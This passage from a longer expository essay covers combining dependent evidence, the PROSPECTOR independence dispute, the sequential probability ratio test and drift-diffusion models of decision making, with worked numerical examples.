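| Black, black | 6.0 | infinite | 0.80 | 1 |
| White, black, black | 3.0 | infinite | 0.67 | 1 |

In the last row, every ball in the urn has been drawn and seen, yet the fixed weights still give a one-in-three chance that it was urn 2.

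The error shrinks as the urn grows. If a third of a batch of N widgets is defective, the probability of drawing a second defective widget after a first is (N/3 − 1)/(N − 1). With three widgets this is zero, as for the black ball in urn 2. When the test is whether one third or one sixth of the batch is defective, the second defective widget from a batch of 60 adds 3.2 decibans instead of 3.0. In a batch of 6,000, the difference is negligible.

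### A coin of unknown bias

Observations can also be dependent when nothing physical connects them. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, with all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. The tosses are independent for any particular θ, but they are dependent under the hypothesis "unknown bias" because each toss gives information about θ.

The first head has a probability of 1/2 under both hypotheses, so its weight is zero. But under "unknown bias" it makes high values of θ more probable, so the probability of a second head rises to the average of θ² divided by the average of θ, or (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. For the fair coin it is still 1/2. The second head therefore multiplies the odds on "unknown bias" by 4/3, a weight of 1.2 decibans. A tail instead would multiply them by 2/3.

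After n heads in a row, the factor in favour of "unknown bias" is 2ⁿ/(n + 1). Ten heads give a factor of 93, or nearly 20 decibans. Adding a fixed weight for each toss would give zero decibans however many heads came up, because either result of a single toss has the same probability under both hypotheses. This illustrates Rubin's reminder to Good that observations are generally dependent under a composite hypothesis, even when they are independent under each of its component hypotheses.

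### Two correlated readings

When measurement errors are correlated, adding the log-likelihood ratios as if the readings were independent can overstate or understate the evidence. Suppose two readings, x₁ and x₂, are each normally distributed with variance 1. Both have mean +m under H₁ and −m under H₂, and their correlation is r under either hypothesis.

The weight of one reading alone is the difference between two squared distances, [(x + m)² − (x − m)²]/2 = 2mx nats. Adding fixed weights gives 2m(x₁ + x₂). The joint normal distribution gives the true weight:

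2m(x₁ + x₂) / (1 + r)

If m is 0.5 and both readings are 1, each reading alone provides 1 nat of evidence, so fixed addition gives 2 nats regardless of the correlation.

| Correlation r | Fixed addition, in nats | True weight, in nats | True probability of H₁ from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.98 |

When the correlation is positive, the errors tend to push both readings the same way, so a second high reading partly repeats the first error. Negatively correlated errors tend to cancel in the sum, which makes the sum more reliable. When r = 1, the second reading is a copy of the first, and the total is only 1 nat.

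Once the first reading is in the total, the correct weight for the second is 2m(x₂ − rx₁)/(1 + r), which is positive only when x₂ is greater than rx₁. If r = 0.5 and the first reading is 1, a second reading of 0.3 is evidence against H₁, although it would support H₁ on its own.

Even small correlations cause large errors when there are many readings. If every pair of n readings has correlation r, the true weight is the fixed total divided by 1 + (n − 1)r. A hundred readings that average 1, with m = 0.5 and r = 0.5, have a fixed total of 100 nats but a true weight of only 1.98. The true weight of such readings stays below 2 nats no matter how many arrive.

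### When a dependent witness is worth more

The same two-way effect occurs with testimony. In *Integrating dependent evidence*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018) imagine two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50 per cent, and each expert has a 20 per cent error rate when working alone. In one version, Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own. They assume that reading it halves Bailey's error rate if Campbell is right and doubles it if Campbell is wrong.

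| Reports received | Probability of sabotage, independent experts | Probability of sabotage, Bailey has read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both report sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell denies it | 50% | 60% |

Taken alone, Bailey's report is stronger evidence if she has seen Campbell's, because it carries some of his information. Her agreement with Campbell is weaker evidence, since she may have followed him into an error. Her disagreement is stronger evidence, because she reached her conclusion after reading the opposite one. The size of these effects depends on the assumed error rates, and Pilditch and colleagues treat how to adjust them as an open question.

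Fixed addition still gives the wrong total when the values account for the greater accuracy of Bailey's reports. If she has read Campbell's report, hers is worth 7.2 decibans alone and his is worth 6.0. When both report sabotage, adding these values gives 13.2 decibans, but the correct total is 9.5.

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman (2016) writes that fixed updates usually give too much weight to evidence from positively correlated sources and too little to evidence from negatively correlated ones. In his example, radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people died in the Chernobyl disaster seem like strong evidence together, until one learns that all three came from the same telephone interview.

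*Statistical and metastatistical considerations in analysing the desirability of human Bayesian conservatism* (1981) concludes that pure statistics cannot settle which error is more common, but that most real dependence probably calls for smaller revisions of belief than independence would. If so, someone who assumes independence will usually end up with inflated odds. That seems plausible for news reports and repeated measurements, where sources often share errors, but in the simple case of the urn, fixed weights are too cautious.

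### The dispute over PROSPECTOR

Adding a third hypothesis creates a different difficulty, which artificial intelligence researchers argued over in the early 1980s while discussing PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration. Its updating method came from *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976). The method multiplied the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence, assuming that the items were independent given the hypothesis and given its negation.

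For one hypothesis and its negation, this is the ordinary condition for fixed weights. But a program that keeps separate odds on three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, needs independence given every hypothesis and given every negation. In 1981, Edwin Pednault, Steven Zucker and L. V. Muresan claimed to have proved that, under these assumptions, no evidence could change the probability of any hypothesis.

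Pearl (1982), in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, argued that conditional independence was compatible with a list of mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses. His method assumed independence given each hypothesis but not given its negation, so he and Pednault's group were discussing different assumptions. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, agreed with Pednault in a footnote. He thought that Pearl's updating worked correctly but that, in any system satisfying the assumptions, the symptoms would provide no evidence about the diseases.

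Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, disproved the claimed theorem with a counterexample. It has three equally probable hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. E₁ is an irrelevant event with probability 1/2, such as a fair coin landing heads, and E₂ happens exactly when H₁ is true. Since E₁ is independent of everything else, all the independence assumptions hold, but observing E₂ raises the probability of H₁ from 1/3 to 1. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in a 1972 paper by A. B. S. Hussain, on which Pednault's group had relied.

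In Glymour's example, E₂ eliminates two of the hypotheses, and he left open whether the claim might be true if no evidence could do that. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, answered that it was still false. He kept the irrelevant E₁ and gave E₂ probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the three hypotheses. Observing E₂ then raises the probability of H₁ from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers that of H₃ from 1/3 to 1/6, without ruling out any hypothesis.

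In both counterexamples, only one of the two items of evidence changes any hypothesis's probability. Johnson proved that with three or more exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, and independence given each hypothesis and given each negation, **at most one item of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis**. Pednault's group was wrong that no updating was possible, but the assumptions do prevent evidence from accumulating.

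### Johnson's proof

We need to consider only two items of evidence, because the result for every pair implies the result for a longer list. We write a, b and c for P(E₁), P(E₂) and P(E₁, E₂). For the i-th of n hypotheses, hᵢ is the prior probability, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of E₁ and E₂ given that hypothesis. Evidence cannot change a prior probability of 0 or 1, so we assume that each hᵢ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

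Independence given Hᵢ means that E₁, E₂ and Hᵢ occur together with probability hᵢaᵢbᵢ. Independence given the negation of Hᵢ, after multiplying both sides by (1 − hᵢ)², then becomes

(c − hᵢaᵢbᵢ)(1 − hᵢ) = (a − hᵢaᵢ)(b − hᵢbᵢ)

Expanding both sides and cancelling the common term hᵢ²aᵢbᵢ gives

c(1 − hᵢ) − hᵢaᵢbᵢ = ab − ahᵢbᵢ − bhᵢaᵢ

Now add up these equations for all n hypotheses. The priors hᵢ sum to 1, and the terms hᵢaᵢ, hᵢbᵢ and hᵢaᵢbᵢ sum to a, b and c. The result is

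(n − 2)c = (n − 2)ab

If n is greater than 2, then c = ab, so the two items of evidence must be unconditionally independent. Putting ab in place of c in the previous equation and dividing by hᵢ leaves

(a − aᵢ)(b − bᵢ) = 0

One of the brackets must be zero. If a = aᵢ, then E₁ is as probable given Hᵢ as it is overall, so observing it does not change the probability of Hᵢ. If b = bᵢ, the same is true of E₂. With only two hypotheses, n − 2 is zero, so the summed equation does not restrict c and evidence can accumulate.

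The theorem allows different items of evidence to affect different hypotheses. Johnson gives an example with four equally probable hypotheses:

| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | H₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E₁ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of E₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability of the hypothesis after both | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

E₁ changes only the probabilities of H₁ and H₂, and E₂ changes only those of H₃ and H₄.

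### Why the negation causes trouble

The negation of one hypothesis is a mixture of all the others, and evidence changes the proportions of the mixture. Heckerman and Horvitz show this with three equally probable urns. Urn 1 has equal numbers of white and black balls, urn 2 has only white balls, and urn 3 has only black balls. Each ball goes back after the draw, so the draws are independent given any particular urn.

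The first ball is black with probability 1/2 whether or not the urn is urn 1, so either colour has zero weight for urn 1 against its negation. But if the first ball is white, it rules out urn 3, and a black ball on the next draw then rules out urn 2 and makes urn 1 certain. Two black balls lower the probability of urn 1 from 1/3 to 1/5. Fixed weights would leave it at 1/3 after any series of draws.

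The error also affects Jaynes's factory problem, in which one hypothesis is that 99 per cent of the widgets are defective. A set of solutions to Jaynes's exercises, also titled *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, calculates that, if this hypothesis is false, the first widget is defective with probability 2/11. After one defective widget, the probability for the next rises to 7/36, because the "one in three" machine has become more plausible. The weight in favour of "99 per cent" therefore falls from 7.4 decibans for the first defective widget to 7.1 for the second, and approaches 4.7 as more defective widgets appear. Adding 7.4 decibans for each of ten defective widgets would give "99 per cent" a probability of about 0.96, whereas the correct figure is 0.37.

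The remedy is to assume independence given each hypothesis but not given its negation. Johnson uses the example of two instruments measuring the same quantity to explain why this weaker assumption is often reasonable. If their errors are independent, the readings are independent given any exact value of the quantity. But if we know only that the quantity does not have some particular value, the readings remain dependent, because both tend to be close to the true value.

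Heckerman makes a similar point about identifying an aircraft from its speed, fuselage size and heat plume. These clues may well be independent if the aircraft is of a given type, but they are not independent if it is some other type, because the other types range from light planes to bombers. MYCIN's designers introduced certainty factors partly to avoid the independence assumptions of simple Bayesian programs, but Heckerman showed that their rule for combining evidence required stronger assumptions.

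In practice, the remedy means keeping a separate score for each hypothesis and normalising at the end, as in the table for Jaynes's widgets.

### Remedies for dependent evidence

Independence given each hypothesis can also fail. The most direct solution is to treat the dependent observations as a single observation and give each combination its own weight. Charniak recommends this for heart murmurs, where a second murmur is not independent of the first even given heart disease, and doctors learn what the combinations mean. MYCIN could already handle such cases with rules that required several symptoms at once. But each additional yes-or-no symptom doubles the number of combinations. Charniak remarks that a patient's combination of fifty or sixty findings has probably never occurred before, so nobody could have collected statistics on it.

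Conditional weights don't require such a table when the dependence has a formula. For the urn, keeping count of the remaining balls is enough. For the correlated readings, one subtracts rx₁ from the new reading and rescales the result. Both methods give exact totals, but the person adding the evidence must remember something about earlier observations besides the running total.

Another approach is to find a shared cause of the observations. Arterial sclerosis can cause several lung symptoms, and a patient with one of them is likely to have others. Charniak explains that the disease can lead to left heart syndrome, in which blood backs up into the lungs. Once the program includes this syndrome as an intermediate state, it can treat the lung symptoms as independent given the syndrome. One extra probability may then account for the dependence between many pairs of symptoms.

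Belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, apply this idea systematically. Each node represents a proposition or variable, and arrows run to it from the nodes that directly influence it. Each node also has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of those nodes' values. Missing arrows represent assumptions of conditional independence.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) uses a network to model two friends who both say there will be a storm tomorrow, after hearing either the same weather forecast or different ones. The prior probability of a storm is 50 per cent, and a forecast is right 80 per cent of the time. The results correspond to friends who each pass on a forecast correctly 80 per cent of the time. One friend's report raises the probability to 68 per cent. The second friend's report raises it to 82 per cent if they heard different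 forecasts, but only to 76 per cent if they heard the same one.

To find the joint weight of two friends' reports based on the same forecast, we average over whether the forecast predicted a storm. If a storm is coming, both friends report one with probability 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52. If no storm is coming, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The joint weight is log(0.52/0.16), or 5.1 decibans, whereas adding the friends' separate weights would give 6.5.

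Networks can also represent competing explanations. In an example that Heckerman and Horvitz take from Kim and Pearl, a neighbour tells Mr Holmes that his burglar alarm is ringing, and Holmes then hears on the radio that there was an earthquake. The earthquake makes the alarm more probable but a burglary less probable, because it explains the alarm. A fixed rule "if alarm, then burglary" cannot capture this. The network represents it with a table that gives the probability of the alarm for each combination of burglary and earthquake.

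If Holmes then remembers that it is April Fools' Day, he can add this to the network as an influence on the neighbour's call and revise only the table for the call, so the network keeps a weaker form of modularity. But a table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no influence, and exact calculation can become impractical in large networks.

Pilditch and colleagues argue that networks have a deeper limitation. Suppose a third friend, Danny, hears both reports and passes on only his own conclusion. In their example, his report supports the storm equally whether the first two friends used the same forecast or different ones. This happens because their table makes Danny's probability of predicting a storm rise in equal steps with the number of friends who predict one, and the average number is the same in both cases. They attribute the result to using the same table for Danny in both cases,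 which is not quite right, because a different table used in both cases can give different results. If Danny predicted a storm 90 per cent of the time when both friends did and 10 per cent otherwise, the probability of a storm given his report would be 72 per cent with separate forecasts and 69 per cent with a shared one. They are still right that whoever builds the network has to specify how Danny combines the reports and cannot derive from the network how he ought to.

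### Right choices, wrong confidence

Ignoring dependence sometimes doesn't change which disease is chosen. Charniak considers a program that assumes symptoms are unconditionally independent, which is false because some symptoms, such as vomiting and diarrhoea, often occur together. The error affects only the normalising constant, which is the same for every disease, so the probabilities are wrong but their ratios and ranking are unaffected. Falsely assuming that symptoms are independent given each disease can change the ranking, because it can distort some diseases' scores more than others.

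The correlated readings are an intermediate case. The fixed total is always (1 + r) times the true weight, so the two have the same sign. If the prior odds are even, someone who chooses H₁ whenever the total is positive will make the same choices with either calculation. When r is positive, the only error is overconfidence. In the example with r = 0.5, the fixed total gives H₁ a probability of 88 instead of 79 per cent.

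This protection disappears when the prior odds are uneven. If the prior log-odds on H₁ are −1.7 nats, fixed addition gives posterior log-odds of 0.3, which favour H₁, but the correct value is −0.37, which favours H₂.

Uneven dependence can also reverse a choice. Suppose three news reports repeat the same interview, which is worth 3 decibans in favour of a claim, and an independent witness provides 5 decibans against it. From even odds, the correct total is −2 decibans, so the claim is probably false. Counting the interview three times gives +4 decibans, which makes the claim look probably true.

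## When to stop adding evidence

Someone who can always make another observation must decide when the total is large enough. A codebreaker who stopped too early would often pair the wrong messages, while stopping too late would leave less time for other pairs. Turing's solution was to stop when the total reached a bound chosen in advance. George Barnard and Abraham Wald separately worked out the same solution and published it in the 1940s. When observations are very frequent and each adds very little evidence, this procedure becomes the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of simple decisions in psychology.

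### The sequential probability ratio test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) decides between two simple hypotheses, H₁ and H₂:

1. Choose an upper and a lower bound, and start the total at zero.
2. Make an observation and add its weight of evidence in favour of H₁.
3. If the total has reached the upper bound, stop and accept H₁. If it has reached the lower bound, stop and accept H₂.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

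*The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (Gold and Shadlen, 2007) illustrates the test with a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A head adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 nats in favour of the trick coin, and a tail subtracts 0.223. If each kind of error is allowed 5 per cent of the time, the tossing stops when the total reaches about +2.94 or −2.94 nats. Seventeen heads or fourteen tails in a row would be enough, but most series contain both and last much longer.

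The bounds follow from the error rates. Let α be the probability of accepting H₁ when H₂ is true, and β the probability of accepting H₂ when H₁ is true. Let R₁ and R₂ be the likelihood ratios at the upper and lower bounds. Every series of observations that ends at the upper bound is at least R₁ times as probable under H₁ as under H₂. Together, these series have probability 1 − β under H₁ and α under H₂, so

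1 − β ≥ R₁ × α

The same reasoning for series that end at the lower bound gives

β ≤ R₂ × (1 − α)

If the total always lands exactly on a bound, both lines become equations, and the bounds are

upper bound = ln[(1 − β)/α]

lower bound = ln[β/(1 − α)]

With α = β = 0.05, the upper bound is ln 19, or 2.94 nats (12.8 decibans), and the lower bound is −2.94 nats. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.10, the bounds are 4.50 and −2.29 nats. The bounds depend only on the error rates, so they are the same for coins, letters or spikes.

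Usually the total passes the bound by a small amount, which makes the formulas approximate. With the urns from the previous section, if each ball goes back after the draw, each draw doubles or halves the odds, so the likelihood ratio can be 16 or 32 but never the bound of 19. The test therefore stops when one colour leads by five balls, at odds of 32 to 1, and the error rate is 1/33, or 3 per cent instead of 5.

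Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, shows that the approximation does little harm. If both target error rates are 5 per cent, neither actual rate can exceed 5.3 per cent, and their sum cannot exceed 10 per cent. The main risk is that the test is stricter than necessary and requires too many observations.

### How many observations the test needs

Wald found a simple relation between the length of a test and the weights it adds:

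expected total at the end = expected number of observations × mean weight of one observation

This needs a proof because the number of observations depends on their values. MIT's lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give a short one. Whether the test makes a tenth observation depends only on the first nine, so the tenth, if it is made, has the same average weight as any other.

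With 5 per cent errors and H₁ true, the total ends near 2.94 nats 95 per cent of the time and near −2.94 otherwise, so its average final value is 2.65. Each toss of the trick coin adds 0.0201 nats on average, so the test needs about 130 tosses.

If readings are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +m under H₁ or −m under H₂, a reading x has a weight of 2mx, which averages 2m² when H₁ is true. Ignoring overshoot, the SPRT then needs an average of 2.65/(2m²) readings, or about 1.33/m². A test of fixed size adds n readings and chooses by the sign of the sum. The sum has mean nm and standard deviation √n under H₁, so an error rate of 5 per cent requires m√n = 1.645, and n is about 2.71/m². If m is 0.1, the SPRT needs 132 readings on average and the fixed test needs 271.

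The SPRT needs fewer readings on average than a fixed test because it stops early in easy cases, when the first few readings have made the answer clear. For the urns, the SPRT averages 14.1 draws with an error rate of 3 per cent. Choosing the majority colour in a fixed number of draws takes 23 draws to bring the error rate below 5 per cent, to 4.8 per cent.

Lehmann gives an example with unequal error rates. One hypothesis is that 5 per cent of trials succeed, and the other is that 17 per cent do. The target error rates are 5 and 10 per cent. Wald's approximate bounds give actual error rates of 3.1 and 9.9 per cent. They require an average of 31.4 observations under the first hypothesis and 30.0 under the second, while a test with a fixed sample size needs 57.

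The saving is an average, so a particular run may last longer than the fixed test. Even the average can be longer if neither hypothesis is true. In Lehmann's example, the hypotheses are success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and the error rates are 0.5 per cent. A fixed test needs 160 observations. If the true rate is 0.5, the SPRT's total is equally likely to rise or fall with each observation, and it takes 170 observations on average to reach a bound.

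### Why no other test is faster

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that an SPRT with one bound above zero and one below minimizes the expected number of observations, both when H₁ is true and when H₂ is true, among all tests whose two error rates are no higher than its own. These include tests that use a fixed number of observations and tests with any other stopping rule. The theorem requires two simple hypotheses and observations that are independent and identically distributed under each. The MIT notes call the result unexpectedly strong, since one might have expected another test to save observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other.

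Lehmann's proof begins by inventing a loss for each observation and for each kind of error. The aim is to find the plan with the lowest expected total loss. Let p be the current probability of H₁. Accepting H₂ now has an expected loss proportional to p, and accepting H₁ now has one proportional to 1 − p. When p is close to 0 or 1, one of these losses is tiny, so stopping is best. If the loss per observation is small enough, it is better to continue for a middle range of p.

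If the decision-maker continues, the new observation changes p but nothing else about the problem. The money already spent can't be recovered, the supply of observations is unlimited, and each one will be as informative as the last. The best plan therefore keeps the same two limits on p throughout. For a given prior, a limit on p is equivalent to a limit on the total weight of evidence, so the best plan is an SPRT.

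The last step removes the invented costs. For any SPRT and any prior, some choice of observation cost and error penalties gives that SPRT the lowest expected total cost. A rival test with no higher error rates has no higher expected penalties, so it cannot need fewer observations on average. This average weights the two hypotheses by their prior probabilities. But the result holds for every prior, including those that make H₁ or H₂ almost certain, so it must hold under each hypothesis separately.

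If a deadline is approaching, or later observations are less informative, the value of continuing changes with time, and so do the best limits. Fixed limits can also stop being best when easy and hard decisions are mixed, because p alone no longer describes everything the decision-maker knows.

Suppose that a reward depends only on the error rate and the mean decision time, and that taking longer never increases it. One example is the reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) shows that an SPRT with suitable bounds then earns at least as much as any other procedure.

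### Turing's variance rule

The weight of evidence from a single comparison of messages can be far from the average, so Turing also worked out how much the weights would vary. He assumed that the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the weight is measured in nats, the variance must then be twice the mean. Good reports this result without deriving it, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

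A total of w nats is, by definition, eʷ times as probable under H₁ as under H₂. To get the distribution under H₂, we therefore multiply the distribution under H₁ by e⁻ʷ. Leaving out the constant factor in front of the normal curve, and completing the square, we get

exp[−(w − μ)²/(2σ²)] × e⁻ʷ = exp[−(w − μ + σ²)²/(2σ²)] × exp(σ²/2 − μ)

The first factor on the right is a normal curve with the same variance and a mean of μ − σ². Probabilities under H₂ must also add up to 1, so the last factor must equal 1. So σ² = 2μ, and the mean under H₂ is −μ.

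The standard deviation of a weight of evidence, in decibans, is about three times the square root of its mean. If a comparison has an expected weight of 10 decibans in favour of the truth, its standard deviation is about 9.3 decibans, and about one such comparison in seven will favour the wrong hypothesis. The rule also holds approximately for the total of many independent weights, provided each is small.

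### The drift-diffusion model

Now suppose that evidence arrives continuously, at an average rate of μ nats per second in favour of the truth. If we divide each second into n short intervals, then by Turing's rule each interval adds a weight with mean μ/n and variance 2μ/n. After t seconds, the total has mean μt and variance 2μt, however finely we divide the time. As n increases, the jumps shrink and the total approaches a continuous, jittery path.

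A brain may keep its total in some other unit, such as spikes, so the general form of the model has separate constants for the average movement and the noise:

dx = A dt + c dW

Here x is the decision variable and dx is its change over a short time dt. A is the drift, the average change per unit of time. The term c dW is random noise with mean 0 and variance c² dt. Suppose that the drift is +A under H₁ and −A under H₂. Over a short interval Δt, the change Δx is then normally distributed with mean +AΔt or −AΔt and variance c²Δt, and its weight of evidence is

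[(Δx + AΔt)² − (Δx − AΔt)²] / (2c²Δt) = 2AΔx/c²

The changes are independent, so their weights add. If the hypotheses were equally probable at the start, and x started at zero, then

log-odds = 2Ax/c²

Time cancels out, so a given value of x corresponds to the same number of nats whether it took a tenth of a second or ten seconds to reach.

If the decision-maker stops when x reaches +z or −z, the model is therefore an SPRT with bounds of 2Az/c² nats on either side of zero. A continuous path cannot jump past a bound, so Wald's formulas are exact. Solving ln[(1 − error rate)/error rate] = 2Az/c² gives

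error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

The average value of x at the end is z × (1 − 2 × error rate), which equals z tanh(Az/c²). By Wald's relation, dividing this by the drift gives the mean decision time:

mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

The table shows the results when A and c are both 1 and time is in seconds.

| Bound z | Log-odds at the bound, in nats | Error rate | Mean decision time |
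|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 2.99 |

Moving the bounds outwards makes decisions slower and more accurate. Raising the bound from 2 to 3 adds about a second and prevents fewer than two errors in a hundred. If correct answers earn rewards, the extra accuracy may not be worth the time. Bogacz and colleagues derive an equation for the bound with the highest reward rate. If each trial includes three seconds besides the decision time, and errors carry no extra penalty, the best bound in this example is about 0.84, which gives errors on about 16 per cent of trials.

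When an experimenter fixes the viewing time, it is best to choose by the sign of x at the end. Reaching an error rate of 5 per cent then takes 2.71c²/A² seconds, compared with a mean of 1.33c²/A² seconds when the observer decides when to stop. These match the earlier figures for normal readings, which ignored overshoot, but here there is no overshoot.

### How psychologists came to the model

Psychologists had long measured errors and response times in simple choices, and the SPRT offered a way to explain both together. Donald Laming applied the test to choice reactions in 1968, following a 1960 paper by Mervyn Stone. Bogacz and colleagues describe Laming's participant as someone who makes a series of brief observations and adds up their log-likelihood ratios. This implies that the participant internally represents how probable each observation is under each stimulus. Stephen Link and Richard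 Heath published another random-walk theory in 1975, and Roger Ratcliff applied the continuous version to memory retrieval in 1978.

The model has succeeded partly because its response times have the same shape of distribution as human ones. Most paths reach a bound fairly soon, but a few take much longer, so the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. To fit human response times, researchers add a non-decision time for seeing the stimulus and making the movement.

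The basic model also predicts that errors take exactly as long as correct answers if the path starts midway between the bounds. This prediction often fails, as errors in real experiments are sometimes faster than correct answers and sometimes slower. The model predicts equal times because each path to the wrong bound has a mirror image about zero that reaches the correct bound after the same time and is exp(2Az/c²) times as probable. This factor is the same for fast and slow paths, so the two distributions of decision times have the same shape.

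Ratcliff's extended model therefore adds variation from trial to trial. O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues, in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, list three quantities that vary in the popular version: the non-decision time, the starting point and the drift.

Variation in the non-decision time leaves the identity with the SPRT intact, because it affects only what happens before and after the decision.

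A variable starting point produces fast errors, because a path that starts near the wrong bound can reach it quickly. The variability also breaks the identity, because x then includes a random amount that is not evidence. Moving the starting point is correct only when it reflects a real difference in prior probability.

A variable drift produces slow errors, because most errors happen on trials with a weak drift, which also take longer. It breaks the identity in a different way. If the drift has mean +m or −m and standard deviation s across trials, then after time t

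log-odds = 2mx / (c² + s²t)

The longer x takes to reach a given value, the closer to zero the log-odds now are at that value, since a slow rise suggests a weak drift. So a fixed bound on x is no longer a fixed bound on the log-odds.

Bogacz and colleagues fitted the extended model to people who judged whether dots were moving left or right and earned one cent per correct answer. For one typical participant, they estimated a mean drift of 1, a drift variation of 0.31 and a noise of 0.33. In this person's most careful condition, the bound was 0.26. By the formula above, ignoring the starting point, reaching that bound gave 3.3 nats of evidence after half a second and 2.5 nats after a full second. In the same person's quickest condition, the bound was 0.16, barely outside the range of starting points, and errors were faster than correct answers.

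So the version that fits behaviour best is not the one identical to the SPRT. A good fit doesn't show that drift varies, because bounds that move inwards during a decision can also produce slow errors.

### Which competing models reduce to drift-diffusion

The drift-diffusion model has a single total, which can be positive or negative. Models closer to the brain usually have two groups of neurons, one for each answer. Bogacz and colleagues compared drift-diffusion with five other models, after simplifying them so that every influence was proportional to its cause. Four of the five become the drift-diffusion model under certain conditions.

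| Model | How it accumulates | When it becomes drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | One total that decays or feeds its own growth | No decay and no self-driven growth |
| Mutual inhibition | Two decaying totals, each suppressing the other | Decay and inhibition are equal and strong |
| Feedforward inhibition | Two totals, each adding its own input and subtracting its rival's | Subtraction is as strong as addition |
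| Pooled inhibition | Two self-exciting totals that share a pool of inhibitory neurons | Self-excitation cancels decay, and inhibition is strong and fast |
| Race | Two independent totals | Never, if the decision-maker chooses when to stop |

The mutual inhibition model, from Marius Usher and James McClelland, shows how the reduction works. Two totals, y₁ and y₂, receive inputs I₁ and I₂. Each decays at rate k and suppresses the other with strength w:

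dy₁ = (−ky₁ − wy₂ + I₁) dt + noise

dy₂ = (−ky₂ − wy₁ + I₂) dt + noise

Subtracting the second line from the first gives an equation for the difference, d = y₁ − y₂:

dd = [(w − k)d + I₁ − I₂] dt + noise

If w equals k, the term in d disappears, and the difference drifts at a constant rate. Any imbalance between decay and inhibition makes the difference a distorted sum of the evidence. If decay is stronger, the difference gradually loses old evidence, so late observations count for more. If inhibition is stronger, an early lead grows on its own, so early observations count for more.

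When the experimenter fixes the viewing time, the choice depends only on which total is larger, so equal decay (k) and inhibition (w) are enough to match the drift-diffusion model. When the decision-maker chooses when to stop, the response comes as soon as either total reaches a threshold, so the sum of the two totals also matters. Strong decay and inhibition keep that sum nearly constant. In simulations by Bogacz and colleagues, errors and response times were almost the same as in the drift-diffusion model when k and w were both 100, but substantially different when both were 1.

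The race model fails because its stopping rule doesn't depend on the smaller total. With a threshold of 10, it stops at 10 against 9 just as it does at 10 against 0, although the evidence is far stronger at 10 against 0. If the viewing time is fixed, however, even a race model reaches the best possible accuracy when the larger total determines the choice.

These results make it more plausible that neurons could carry out an SPRT, since several kinds of circuit could do it. They also mean that we cannot identify the circuit from a good fit to behaviour. But real neurons would have to keep decay and inhibition in balance, which is demanding. Bogacz and colleagues mention a more detailed version of the pooled inhibition model, by Kong-Fatt Wong and Xiao-Jing Wang, in which the balance can fail depending on stimulus strength.

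### Banburismus without decibans

In their 2002 comparison with Banburismus, Gold and Shadlen take the running total to be the accumulated difference in firing between neurons that respond most strongly to opposite directions of motion. Under several assumptions about how firing varies, this difference is proportional to the weight of evidence.

The analogy fails because a codebreaker's bound of 20 decibans always meant odds of 100 to 1, while the odds at a bound on a difference in spikes depend on the stimulus. The log-odds at that bound are 2Az/c², and the drift A increases with the coherence of the dots. For example, if the drift is proportional to coherence, with z and c fixed, and the log-odds at the bound are 2.94 nats at a coherence of 12.8 per cent, they are 5.88 nats at 25.6 per cent.

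| Coherence | Log-odds at the bound, in nats | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 3.2% | 0.74 | 68% |
| 6.4% | 1.47 | 81% |
| 12.8% | 2.94 | 95% |
| 25.6% | 5.89 | 99.7% |

The monkey could work out the correct log-odds at the bound only if it knew the coherence of the dots it had just watched. Gold and Shadlen suggest that it could instead raise and lower the bound by trial and error until rewards came as fast as possible, without knowing the factor that converts spikes into nats. The monkey's overall success rate would then give the bound a value in nats, but this would be an average across coherences, so it would overstate the evidence from weak motion and understate the evidence from strong motion.

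Fitting a model to behaviour cannot show whether a decision-maker knows the scale. Multiplying A, c and z by the same number changes neither the error rate nor the response times, so researchers have to fix one of them. They usually set c to 1, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains, and read the drift as a signal-to-noise ratio. A researcher can calculate the log-odds at the bound from the fitted values, but this does not show that the participant could.

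The 2014 paper *Perceptual decision making* proves that when a decision-maker explicitly updates probabilities, the log-odds follow the same equation as the drift-diffusion model. An observer who calculates probabilities can therefore make the same choices, with the same response times, as one who only adds spikes.

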